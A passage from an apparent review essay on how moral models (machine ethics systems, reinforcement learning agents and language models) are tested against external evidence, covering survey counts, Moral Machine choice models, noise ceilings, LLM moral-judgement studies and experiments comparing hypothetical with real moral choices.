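Their summary says that over half of the papers had an informal evaluation or none, and that the rest split about evenly between tests and proofs. Counting the entries in their classification gives slightly different numbers:

| Evaluation | Entries (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Test against experts | 6 |
| Test against non-experts | 7 |
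| Test against laws | 4 |
| Formal proof | 10 |
| Informal only | 14 |
| None | 11 |

There are 50 entries because one paper describes two machines and appears twice. The rows add up to 52 because one paper used both experts and non-experts, and another had both a test and a proof. Exactly half of the entries had an informal evaluation or none, and tests outnumbered proofs 16 to 10.

That means about a third of the machines were tested against some outside standard, but the standards varied widely. Two of the four tests against laws used Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which come from science fiction stories. In these experiments, by Winfield and colleagues and by Vanderelst and Winfield, one robot had to keep a human, played by a second robot, away from danger such as a hole in the floor. The experiments help show whether a robot can apply the rules while it moves around. But the researchers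 had built the same rules into the robot, so the rules weren't an independent moral standard.

An expert test may also show little about how well a program works in practice. One of the six is about MedEthEx, a program that learned rules from biomedical ethicists' verdicts and was meant to advise nurses on questions such as whether to try again when a patient refuses an antibiotic. Nallur (2020) points out in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that its developers never tried it with human users in a real setting.

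The selection of papers could bias the count in either direction. When the same author had described similar systems in several publications, Tolmeijer and colleagues kept only the most comprehensive one, so they may have missed tests that were published separately. Leaving out simulations of emerging ethics presumably raised the share of tested models, since the example they give is an evolutionary algorithm "without any validation". The classification needed few changes after they sent it to the original authors. Of the 45 they contacted, 18 replied, and the replies led to changes in six features of four papers.

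### Dilemmas in place of data

According to Nallur, many researchers who have no outside data test their machines on a well-known dilemma. One example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. The researchers count the implementation as a success if the machine resolves the dilemma in a particular way. Nallur calls the dilemma a "validation proxy".

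When a program is tested on a stock dilemma, the programmer knows the dilemma and the desired answer in advance. A program that minimises deaths will divert the tram, and one that forbids killing as a means may refuse to, but both can pass because each does what its programmer intended. This is verification, and it is still worth doing. Nallur notes that a small change to the code of Vanderelst and Winfield's robot, even a typo, could completely reverse its priorities, and a stock dilemma might well expose that. But it can't show how the machine would cope with a situation nobody had in mind, and Nallur thinks an autonomous agent has to be able to do this. He sees no real alternative to careful experiments, but they are expensive, which he says is why the field relies on dilemmas.

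*Computational Machine Ethics*, a more recent survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), divides the work into three stages: the source of a machine's ethics, its method of deciding and its evaluation. Under evaluation, they separate computational efficiency from ethical performance, which they split into normative and descriptive. In their terms, descriptive ethics is about how people actually behave and judge, while normative ethics sets criteria for how they should behave. The distinction is helpful because a machine could do well on one and badly on the other. They describe evaluation as something that "certain studies" do, whereas every machine needs a source and a method. However, they aimed for a representative overview, not an exhaustive one, so their survey can't be used to estimate how common testing is.

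### Reinforcement learning agents

Only about a tenth of the papers in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey relied purely on learning. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) set out to fill this gap in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They searched seven databases, found 605 results and narrowed them down to papers on reinforcement learning and ethics published before 4 January 2024. They report that 62 papers remained in their introduction, but 48 in the caption to their diagram of the selection process. Their classification tables list 50 different papers, which suggests that 48 is closer to the correct number.

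Vishwanath and colleagues recorded where researchers tested their agents, but not how many papers used outside data. The most popular settings involved sharing resources fairly, often in a grid world, a simulated board where agents move from square to square, forage, and can share or steal. Other agents had to avoid forbidden squares. In two papers, the agent played a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counted as unethical. Four papers from one team used a game in which agents find rubbish in their way and must learn to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Only two papers, one on electricity grids and one on financial markets, used what Vishwanath and colleagues call "moderately sophisticated simulations".

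Some of the settings had little to do with ethics. In one, a robot chef learned to cook meals its owner would like, and in another, an agent learned to play Tetris while taking into account where people preferred the colours to go.

Different teams very rarely used the same setting, so researchers generally compared their agent with a baseline that had no representation of ethics. Such a baseline is easy to beat. If one Pac-Man agent loses points for eating ghosts and another doesn't, the first should eat fewer ghosts. The comparison confirms that the penalty affects learning, but doesn't show that this way of representing ethics is better than another. To test that, the researchers would need a rival ethical agent in the same game, and even then they would learn only which agent did better by the game's own scoring.

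Two of the review's categories could make testing against outside evidence look more common than it is. Vishwanath and colleagues class 28 papers as empirical, but these include experiments run entirely in simulation, among them several on sharing resources and avoiding forbidden states. They also list 13 papers under "human expert values", where the ethics came from people, for example through demonstrations. The researchers used this outside information mainly to build the agent, which is calibration, so they would still need new data from people to test the result.

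### Language models

The main source on simulated populations of language model agents is a review by Larooij and Törnberg, who drew studies from the references of five earlier surveys and a database search in March 2025. The journal version covers 35 studies on subjects from epidemics to online debate, and only some of them concern moral decisions. In the preprint, they report that many studies relied solely on someone's impression that the agents were believable. They conclude that even the most rigorous validation they found didn't adequately establish operational validity.

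Studies of how single language models handle moral questions compare the model with something external far more often than the older work on machine ethics did. For *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar searched three scholarly search engines and repositories between March and July 2025, with help from AI search tools. They then followed citations in both directions until six rounds had turned up nothing more to add. This left 69 papers, 34 of them from 2024. Of the 69, 52 (75%) scored the model against a reference standard, usually the judgements of crowd workers or experts.

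It is also a narrow kind of comparison. All but one of the papers asked for a verdict on a case, and 66 used a fixed set of cases, which ranged in size from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. Only two had interactive scenarios, where the model's choices affect what happens next. The cases came from these sources, with some papers using more than one:

| Source of the cases | Papers (of 69) |
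|---|---|
| Artificial dilemmas | 37 |
| Everyday situations that someone made up | 24 |
| Cases found in the world | 14 |

The found cases include posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. If the posts are honest, the conflicts really happened, but the model reads one party's written account, and that person has already picked out what matters. Almost all the papers likewise used cases whose moral features had already been picked out. Only three tested whether a model could detect when it needed more information before judging, which a care robot would have to do all the time.

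Fixed cases are also more likely to leak into training data, and Snoswell and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse with newer models. Some researchers now generate new dilemmas at test time to avoid this.

Besides the 52 papers with a reference standard, Snoswell and colleagues counted 28 that checked whether a model's judgements were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 10 that assessed whether its verdicts were reasonable without requiring a particular answer. They want to see more of both because they doubt that contested moral questions have a single correct answer. However, consistency is an internal check, so a model can pass it and still be biased, for example by always siding with the landlord in a dispute.

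### Why the counts don't add up to one number

The results of these two reviews can't be meaningfully pooled because the reviews selected their samples differently. Tolmeijer and colleagues included machines whether or not anyone had evaluated them, and found 16 tests among 50 entries (32%). Snoswell and colleagues included only papers that contained an empirical evaluation, and found a reference standard in 52 of 69 (75%). Their sample therefore excluded any paper that proposed a moral language model without testing it. A combined figure of 57% (68 of 119) would mix a share of machines with a share of evaluations. For the same reason, the difference between 32% and 75% doesn't show that researchers have become more careful.

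The reviews also count different things as evidence. Tolmeijer and colleagues count a comparison with Asimov's laws as a test, but it is hardly what Larooij and Törnberg mean by external validation. Vishwanath and colleagues have no category for outside tests. The samples overlap too. A 2023 paper by Pan and colleagues, which measured how agents trade off reward against ethical behaviour, appears in the reviews of both reinforcement learning and language models.

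All of this is somewhat out of date. According to Snoswell and colleagues, the number of papers on the moral competence of language models has been doubling about every 14 months. If that continued after their search ended in July 2025, about half of the papers that exist in October 2026 are missing from their counts.

The reviews support the rough generalization that when researchers compare a model with something external, they usually use opinions about described cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues' scheme has no category for records of a machine in use, and the reference standards that Snoswell and colleagues describe are also judgements. Such records may still exist, but they must have been rare enough that the reviewers saw no need to count them separately.

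### Can early work do without tests?

Tolmeijer and colleagues say that informal evaluation may be acceptable in papers that lack a proper one, either because the work is mainly theoretical or because it is so hard to settle what a moral machine should be measured against.

Some papers have a good reason for not testing their models against outside evidence. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, for example, translated the doctrine of double effect into formal logic. Roughly, this doctrine permits some actions with harmful side effects, but not if the harm is the means to the good result. A survey of the public wouldn't show whether their logic captures the doctrine, and they offered a proof instead. Cloos described a household robot called Utilibot that would choose whatever had the highest expected utility. Tolmeijer and colleagues say the proposal reads like a realistic thought experiment, so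 there was nothing to test yet.

But that excuse doesn't apply to most of the untested work, because only 8 of the 25 entries with an informal evaluation or none were purely about how to represent an ethical theory or choose between theories. The other 17 described machines that judge or select actions. One was Arkin's proposal for controlling lethal robots on the battlefield, which he illustrated with example scenarios. Such a proposal can still contribute to theory if the claim is only that the system could be built. Example scenarios aren't enough to show that the system would make a robot behave ethically in a war.

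The second reason is weaker, and the best reply comes from Tolmeijer and colleagues themselves, who argue that hard dilemmas are rare in ordinary life and that in many domains both experts and the public largely agree about what is acceptable. If so, researchers could begin with the cases where people agree. They could test a medication reminder, for example, without first settling disagreements about trolley problems. Tolmeijer and colleagues ask for this kind of test set, with typical cases from one domain and answers that its experts accept.

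The history of social simulation suggests the risks of developing theory for too long without testing it. Thomas Schelling's influential models from the early 1970s seemed to show that segregation emerges from people's dislike of the other group. According to Larooij and Törnberg, this disregarded the dominant explanations in social science, such as structural racism and redlining (the practice of denying loans to certain neighbourhoods). The models showed that one mechanism could produce segregation, but it was easy to read them as explaining why actual cities are segregated. Some critics concluded that simulations without validation are "void of meaning", which goes too far. They had a stronger practical objection, which was that other researchers could almost never replicate such simulations and that some published findings turned out to be software bugs.

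The defence also depends on the work being at an early stage. Vishwanath and colleagues date the rapid growth of machine ethics from a 2006 workshop, but in 2024 they described the systematic evaluation of ethical reinforcement learning agents as still an open problem.

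## Comparing models with people's stated moral judgements

Asking people to judge described cases is the easiest way to get outside evidence about a moral model. The largest collection of such judgements comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on in 2018. Visitors see a self-driving car that can't stop, and choose whether it should stay in its lane or swerve. Either choice kills someone. The potential victims are drawn from twenty types of character, including girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs, and pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in over 200 countries.

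The answers concern what an imaginary car should do, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would do when driving. But they can show that a model is wrong if it is meant to describe how people judge such cases.

### From answers to predictions

Suppose a researcher wants to explain the choices between two groups of pedestrians. The standard model gives each type of character i a utility uᵢ, which measures how strongly people want to save that character. The value of a side is the sum over everyone on it:

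v(side) = Σ uᵢ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of characters of type i. The probability that someone saves the left side is then a logistic function of the difference between the two values:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[v(left) − v(right)]))

The probability of saving the left side is 0.5 when the two sides have equal value, and it rises towards 1 as the left side becomes more valuable. If the left side is worth 2 and the right side 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people will save the left side.

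To test this model, the researcher first needs a sample of cases and people. Some cases must have more characters on one side than the other. If the numbers were always equal, she could add 10 to every character's utility without changing any prediction, so she couldn't tell from the data how much people care about saving more lives. The Moral Machine avoids this problem by including dilemmas with unequal numbers. Its sample of people is weaker, because it consists of whoever chose to visit the website.

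She then finds the utilities that best fit part of the data, often 80%, and uses them to predict the rest. The way she splits the data determines what the test shows. If she holds back random answers, the model may have to predict new answers to dilemmas that were already in the fitted data. Holding back whole dilemmas tests whether the model can predict answers to new ones, and holding back all of some people's answers tests whether it can predict the answers of new people.

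The score is only meaningful in comparison with those of other models. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used the Moral Machine data to test a very simple model that gave every character, including pets, the same weight. It predicted 57.1% of held-out answers, while a model with a separate utility for each type of character predicted 73.2%. So most of the second model's accuracy above chance comes from distinguishing between types of character.

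Before interpreting the utilities, the researcher should also check that the study can recover them. She picks some utilities, uses the model to generate artificial answers to the real cases, and fits the model to those answers. If the fitted utilities aren't close to the ones she picked, the values fitted to real people's answers aren't reliable, even if the model predicts those answers well. The design with equal numbers on both sides would fail this check.

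### The noise ceiling

When people disagree about a case, a model that doesn't know who is answering can't predict every answer correctly. In the example with values of 2 and 1, even a model with exactly the right utilities can do no better than predict "left", which is right for 73% of people. This limit is called the noise ceiling. If a share p of people choose left, the ceiling is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the ceiling for a whole study is the average over its cases. An accuracy of 75% might therefore be excellent in one study but poor in another, such as one where the values always differ by 3 and the ceiling is 95%.

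Researchers often estimate the ceiling by finding the majority answer to each case and counting how many people gave it. This overestimates the ceiling because the same answers determine both the majority and the score. Suppose three people answer each case by choosing at random between two options. All three will agree in a quarter of the cases and split two to one in the rest, so the majority answer will match 75% of the answers, although the real ceiling is 50%. The error is small when each case has hundreds of answers.

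The highest accuracy a model can reach also depends on its data about each person. The 27% who save the right side might always do so, or everyone might save it about 27% of the time. With enough data on each person, a model could get close to 100% in the first case but would stay at 73% in the second. Researchers have to ask the same people the same question repeatedly to find out which is true.

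### What a neural network finds that a formula misses

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), by the same team, compares several models on 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this for five different splits.

| Model | What it uses | Accuracy (%) |
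|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Whether saving a side requires swerving, and whether its pedestrians are crossing illegally | 63.0 |
| Utilitarian | The summed utilities of the characters | 71.9 |
| Hybrid | Both of the above | 75.6 |
| Final choice model | The hybrid plus further principles and their combinations | 76.8 |
| Neural network | The full description of the dilemma, with no prescribed formula | 76.8 |
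| Majority lookup | The most common answer to each dilemma, not held out | 80.4 |

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are learned from data. This one had over 3,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 22 for the hybrid model. It did worse than the choice models on small samples, and in the earlier paper it overtook them only after training on about 100,000 decisions.

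The majority lookup has the bias described above, so the true ceiling is probably between the network's 76.8% and the lookup's 80.4%. That makes the hybrid's 75.6% rather good. Even if the ceiling is 80.4%, the hybrid achieves 84% of the possible improvement over guessing.

But a model with good overall accuracy can still be badly wrong about some kinds of case. In one dilemma from the earlier paper, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and would hit a cat that is crossing legally if it swerved. The choice model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, but 78% did. The network predicted 80%. The choice model had learned to penalise both illegal crossing and swerving, and these penalties outweighed the difference between a woman and a cat. The team fixed this by adding a principle that favours humans over animals, whoever is breaking the traffic rules.

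Agrawal and colleagues looked for errors in the choice model by comparing it with the network instead of with the raw data. The model disagreed most with the raw data on a dilemma with four humans on one side and a dog and three cats on the other, where 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. They call this result noise, but random variation between people could hardly have shifted 649 answers that far. A recording fault or someone answering repeatedly seems more likely. Either way, comparing the model with the raw data could have led a researcher to waste time trying to explain the result.

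With the new principle added, the choice model made wrong predictions about criminals, whom people were less willing to save over animals. The team tested this in a preregistered experiment, committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. New participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. In all 18 comparisons, they saved the criminal significantly less often than the other humans, by 11% to 28%. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data, because the team used the model to make a specific prediction that could have failed. But it is evidence about public attitudes to criminals, and doesn't show that a self-driving car should act on them.

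Two further experiments tested subtler effects. One tested the model's prediction that people would judge children who cross illegally more harshly if an adult was with them. Three of the four differences the team expected were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they expected no difference showed none. The other experiment was about pedestrians whose right to cross was unclear, and all eight comparisons matched the predictions.

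### Estimating one person's values from eight answers

A visitor to the Moral Machine answers only 13 dilemmas in a session, too few to estimate a separate utility for each of twenty characters. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, dealt with this in two ways. They described the characters by 18 more abstract features, such as being female, old or a doctor, so that one answer about a female doctor tells the model something about women and about doctors. They also assumed that each person's weights resemble those of the group:

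wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights, w_group is the group's average, and Σ describes how much the weights vary between people and which ones tend to vary together. In this hierarchical Bayesian model, the initial estimate of a new person's weights is the group average, and each answer the person gives shifts that estimate. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about an infant changes the estimate for pregnant women too.

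Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler versions, two that gave everybody the same weights and one that treated each person separately. The full model did better than the simpler versions, and its accuracy rose as the group grew from 4 to 128 people. The version that treated people separately didn't improve with a larger group, since it used no information from other people. Kim and colleagues plotted the accuracies as curves but didn't publish exact figures.

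They also tested the model against response times, which they hadn't used to fit it. Among 1,727 visitors from the United States, response times were longer for dilemmas where the model gave both options a probability close to 0.5. This suggests that the model's probabilities can distinguish hard dilemmas from easy ones. However, any other model that gave probabilities close to 0.5 for the same dilemmas would also pass this test.

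### When may people jump the queue?

A model of moral judgement should work for ordinary life as well as for rare events such as runaway cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked people about jumping queues at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. They recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. In one of the 25 scenarios, a customer who is eating soup has dropped his spoon and wants to ask the cashier for another without waiting.

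Participants said whether jumping the queue was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off it would make the person jumping, the people in the queue and everyone combined, and what would happen if everybody in that situation did the same. These ratings measure the considerations that might explain a judgement, whereas the Moral Machine models infer them from choices.

The share of people who accepted queue-jumping varied gradually between scenarios. If everyone had followed a simple rule such as "you may jump the queue only if you don't want the main service", the share would have been close to 0% or 100% in each scenario. The rating about everybody doing the same correlated more strongly with the verdict than any other rating did.

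Awad and colleagues used these results to build a diagram they call a SEP-net, in which features of the scenario can influence the verdict directly or through people's evaluations. The direct link represents quick judgements by rule, and the path through the evaluations represents slower reasoning about consequences or about what everyone could agree to.

The evidence for this structure is weaker than a successful prediction of new data would be, because the researchers decided which links to draw by testing for significant differences in the same data. For the effect of the reason for jumping the queue, they compared every pair of the 25 scenarios on seven ratings, which makes 2,100 tests. At the usual threshold of 5%, about 105 of these would come out significant even if the reason made no difference. It is also unclear whether the ratings caused the verdicts, since someone who has already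 decided that the soup customer is in the right may then rate the harm to others as small. Asking for the verdict before or after the ratings made no significant difference in any scenario. This suggests that answering the rating questions didn't change people's verdicts, but it doesn't show which judgement they form first. One could test the SEP-net properly by writing new scenarios, collecting only ratings from one group, and checking whether the net predicts other people's verdicts.

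### How often people contradict themselves

All these studies asked each person about a case only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people were less likely to recognise the repeats.

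In the second, larger study, 82 people signed up, and the analysis covers the 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons.

One of these comparisons shows how much a noise ceiling depends on whether a model has information about who is answering. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can do little better than chance. But individuals gave their own usual answer 86.4% of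 the time, so a model that predicted each person's usual answer could do far better. The 86.4% is slightly too high as a ceiling, because the same answers were used both to determine each person's usual answer and to measure how often they gave it. Someone who answered 20 times at random would score about 59% on this measure. People who finish a two-week study may also be more consistent than those who drop out.

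Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 in this comparison. As the logistic formula implies, they were also less consistent when the model estimated that they valued the two patients about equally.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often these models would make the same choice across all 5.76 million possible comparisons. Logistic models fitted to different sessions from the same person agreed on 82.7% of them on average. The researchers suggest that people may change how they decide from one session to the next. But when they ran the procedure on artificial answers that followed one fixed set of rules, a test close to the recovery check described earlier, the models agreed on only 89.3%. So about 11 of the 17 percentage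 points of disagreement might come from fitting a model to a few dozen answers. This comparison is rough, since the artificial rules may be easier or harder to recover than those of real people.

### What the interviews add

A fitted weight shows how much a feature affects someone's choices, but not why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. The participants discussed which features should count and then talked through three comparisons, two of them from the study by Boerstler and colleagues.

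Half of them used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a weighted sum can't represent. One participant, for example, cared whether a patient had dependents at all, but didn't want to distinguish between one child losing a parent and two. A linear model has a single weight for the number of dependents, so the step from one child to two must count as much as the step from none to one. Others ignored small differences in waiting time, or thought that dependents mattered only if they were young. A simple sum can't represent this view of dependents either, because the weight of one feature depends on the value of another.

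People also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some favoured patients who had waited a long time because their need was more urgent, and others because it was their turn. In these comparisons, both reasons lead to the same choice, so a model would give waiting time the same weight in both cases. The two reasons would lead to different choices about a patient who had waited for years but was in stable health.

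Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview, two of them about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of these said they might choose differently if they knew more about the patients. A survey that forces a choice between A and B does not show whether an answer is a guess or a firm judgement.

These findings don't show that a more complicated model would predict better. When Keswani and colleagues described five decision strategies to participants, many chose "assign weights to the features and add them up" as closest to their own, although they couldn't say what the weights were. People may also describe their own reasoning incorrectly, and the researchers note that many participants confused what they did with what they would recommend as a policy.

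The obvious test is to fit a linear model and a model with thresholds to the same people and see which better predicts their held-out answers. Boerstler and colleagues added each patient's own features to a model based on the differences between patients and found no improvement. This result doesn't count against Keswani and colleagues, because Boerstler and colleagues added the features as further terms in a weighted sum, which still can't express a threshold.

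### Language models and survey averages

Researchers can give a language model the survey without fitting the model first. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a high correlation between a language model's moral ratings and people's average ratings, which encouraged the idea that such models could stand in for human participants. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed and the method has two problems.

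One problem is contamination, which occurs when test items appear in a model's training data. It matters most if the training data also included the published average ratings for the stories, since the model could then repeat those ratings. Researchers usually can't check for this because they don't know what the training data contained. Rewording the stories helps only if the model fails to recognise them.

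Unpublished cases are safer to use. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* took its dilemmas from both published studies and studies still under review, and gave them to two chatbots in their original wording. Splitting such results by publication status would give a rough test for contamination, because a model that relies on memory should do worse on the unpublished dilemmas.

The other problem is that correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their size. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model rates every act too favourably, by 1.25 points on average, and its ratings are only half as far apart as people's.

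In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. A model can be more uncompromising than people even if it has learned their opinions perfectly. If 73% of people would save the group on the left, a model that always gives the most likely answer will save that group 100% of the time. This gives it the highest possible accuracy on individual answers, but greatly exaggerates how much people agree. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a model should predict the most common answer or reproduce the spread of answers.

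The answers may also depend on details that have nothing to do with morality. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". This strong conclusion seems fair for any study that used only one format.

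### Amplified biases

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) concludes that the models' biases are stronger than people's. One relevant bias is omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. Someone with this bias might refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, even though the disease is more dangerous. If a language model has a stronger form of this bias, it matches the direction of people's judgements but not their size, an error that a correlation can miss.

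Omission bias is tricky to measure in a language model, because the model may be biased towards one of the answer words. A model that answers "no" 80% of the time, whatever the question, will appear to favour inaction in 80% of cases when asked "Should she act?" and action in 80% of cases when asked "Should she refrain from acting?" Averaged over both wordings, it has no omission bias. Recent papers on this problem include *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) and *OMIT the Action* (2026), which aims to measure omission bias independently of framing.

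Small human samples are another weakness. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) asked 25 people which of two individuals was morally better, based on their past acts, and compared their choices with the combined preferences of ten language models. Five of the ten comparisons set a person with one very good and one bad act against a person with two moderately good ones. On these, people's agreement with the models wasn't reliably different from 50%. But with 25 people and five comparisons, the study could easily have missed moderate agreement.

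### The same verdict with different motives

In the most recent comparison, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) examined attributed motives as well as verdicts. In the scenario, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two published samples of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and four possible motives: duty, wanting to help others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five language models, none of them the latest of its kind. For each version of the story, each model answered as 200 different personas whose age, gender and student status matched the human samples.

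This table shows how average ratings on a six-point scale changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
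| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

Like people, all five models rated reporting the fraud as reflecting well on the physician's character and sense of duty. But people didn't think a physician who reported it cared more about helping others, and they suspected the physician was more hostile. All five models rated the physician who reported as much more helpful, and three rated the physician as less hostile.

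The models did well on the usual measure, the correlation between their average character ratings and people's, which was between 0.90 and 0.95 in the smaller sample. Each correlation is calculated from only four averages, one for each thing the physician might do, and Wu and Dreher warn against relying on it. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

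The models' ratings were also related to each other differently from people's. People who saw the physician as hostile tended to think less of his or her character, and this correlation was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Rescaling the models' answers to match people's averages wouldn't remove this difference. However, many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can artificially weaken correlations. Wu and Dreher point out that these correlations are between ratings given together, so they don't show how people or models arrive at a judgement.

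The personas made little difference. An age difference of almost 16 years between personas changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points. The two human samples differed by 0.34 points in how much duty they attributed to the physician, but the corresponding gap in the models never exceeded 0.07. The cause of the human gap is unknown, because the samples read slightly different versions of the story and differed in age and recruitment, but the models didn't reproduce it when given both the matching story and personas.

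Contamination is unlikely to explain these mismatches. The human data were already public, but a model that had memorised them should have matched people better, including on motives.

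## Comparing models with what people do when something is at stake

A model could predict exactly how people judge a physician who reports fraud and still be wrong about how many physicians would report it, since a physician may lose a job by reporting fraud but people risk nothing by judging the decision. A researcher who wants to predict action therefore needs data on what people do, or a reason to think that they do what they say they would. A few experiments have tested whether they do by giving people the same choice on paper and in the laboratory.

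### Money against another person's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 participants £20 each and asked them to make 20 decisions. In each one, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another volunteer, and spending the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. Participants had met the volunteer, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and watched the volunteer's hand react on what they believed was live video. The volunteer was in fact working with the experimenters, who had filmed the shocks earlier. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

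People who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, while those who imagined it kept £1.53. Everyone in the real condition kept some money, compared with 7% in the imagined one. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

The gap is very large, but part of it may come from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked whether participants would spend their £20 to prevent the shocks or keep it, while the real version allowed 20 small compromises. The written version's published mean and its standard deviation of £5.43 are almost exactly what would result if two people kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. Some of those 24 might have kept a few pounds if they had been asked about each shock separately.

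A follow-up with three more imaginary versions supports this suspicion. One had a longer description, one took people through all 20 decisions on a computer, and one copied the real experiment, including the meeting and the sample shock, but with imaginary money and shocks. People kept more money from each version to the next, and in the most realistic one the amount did not differ significantly from that in the real experiment. That group had only 15 people, so if their choices varied about as much as those in the real condition, the study could have missed a difference of around £3. Even so, the result suggests that a short description can mislead a researcher as much as the lack of real money can.

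FeldmanHall and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that imagined money matters little to people compared with a familiar rule against hurting others. A rival explanation is that participants in the real condition didn't believe the shocks were real. However, the researchers excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the 15 most convinced participants still kept £11.75. Among all 20, those with more doubts tended to keep more, but the correlation (0.28) was far from significant in such a small group.

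### Five mice or one

In the money experiment, people behaved more selfishly when the stakes were real. A modeller can't simply correct for this by assuming that people are more selfish than they claim, because the results differ in a dilemma without personal gain.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed students two cages wired to an electroshock machine. When a 20-second timer ran out, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse in the other. No mouse received a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Among 83 students who only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press it.

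One or two weeks before the real choice, students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several in ten standard dilemmas. A rating one point higher on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing to redirect the imaginary shock by 2.14, a significant effect. It multiplied the odds of redirecting the real shock by 1.35, which was not significant. In the real decision, though, students who approved more of such sacrifices pressed the button sooner, doubted themselves less and were less uncomfortable. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

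This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't establish a difference between the groups. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant. One can check this roughly from the published figures. The logarithms of the two odds ratios are 0.76 and 0.30, and dividing each by its test statistic gives standard errors of about 0.35 and 0.36. The difference is therefore

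0.46 / √(0.35² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.9

standard errors, when significance requires about 2. The 95% interval for the real choice runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both no relationship and one as strong as in the imaginary version.

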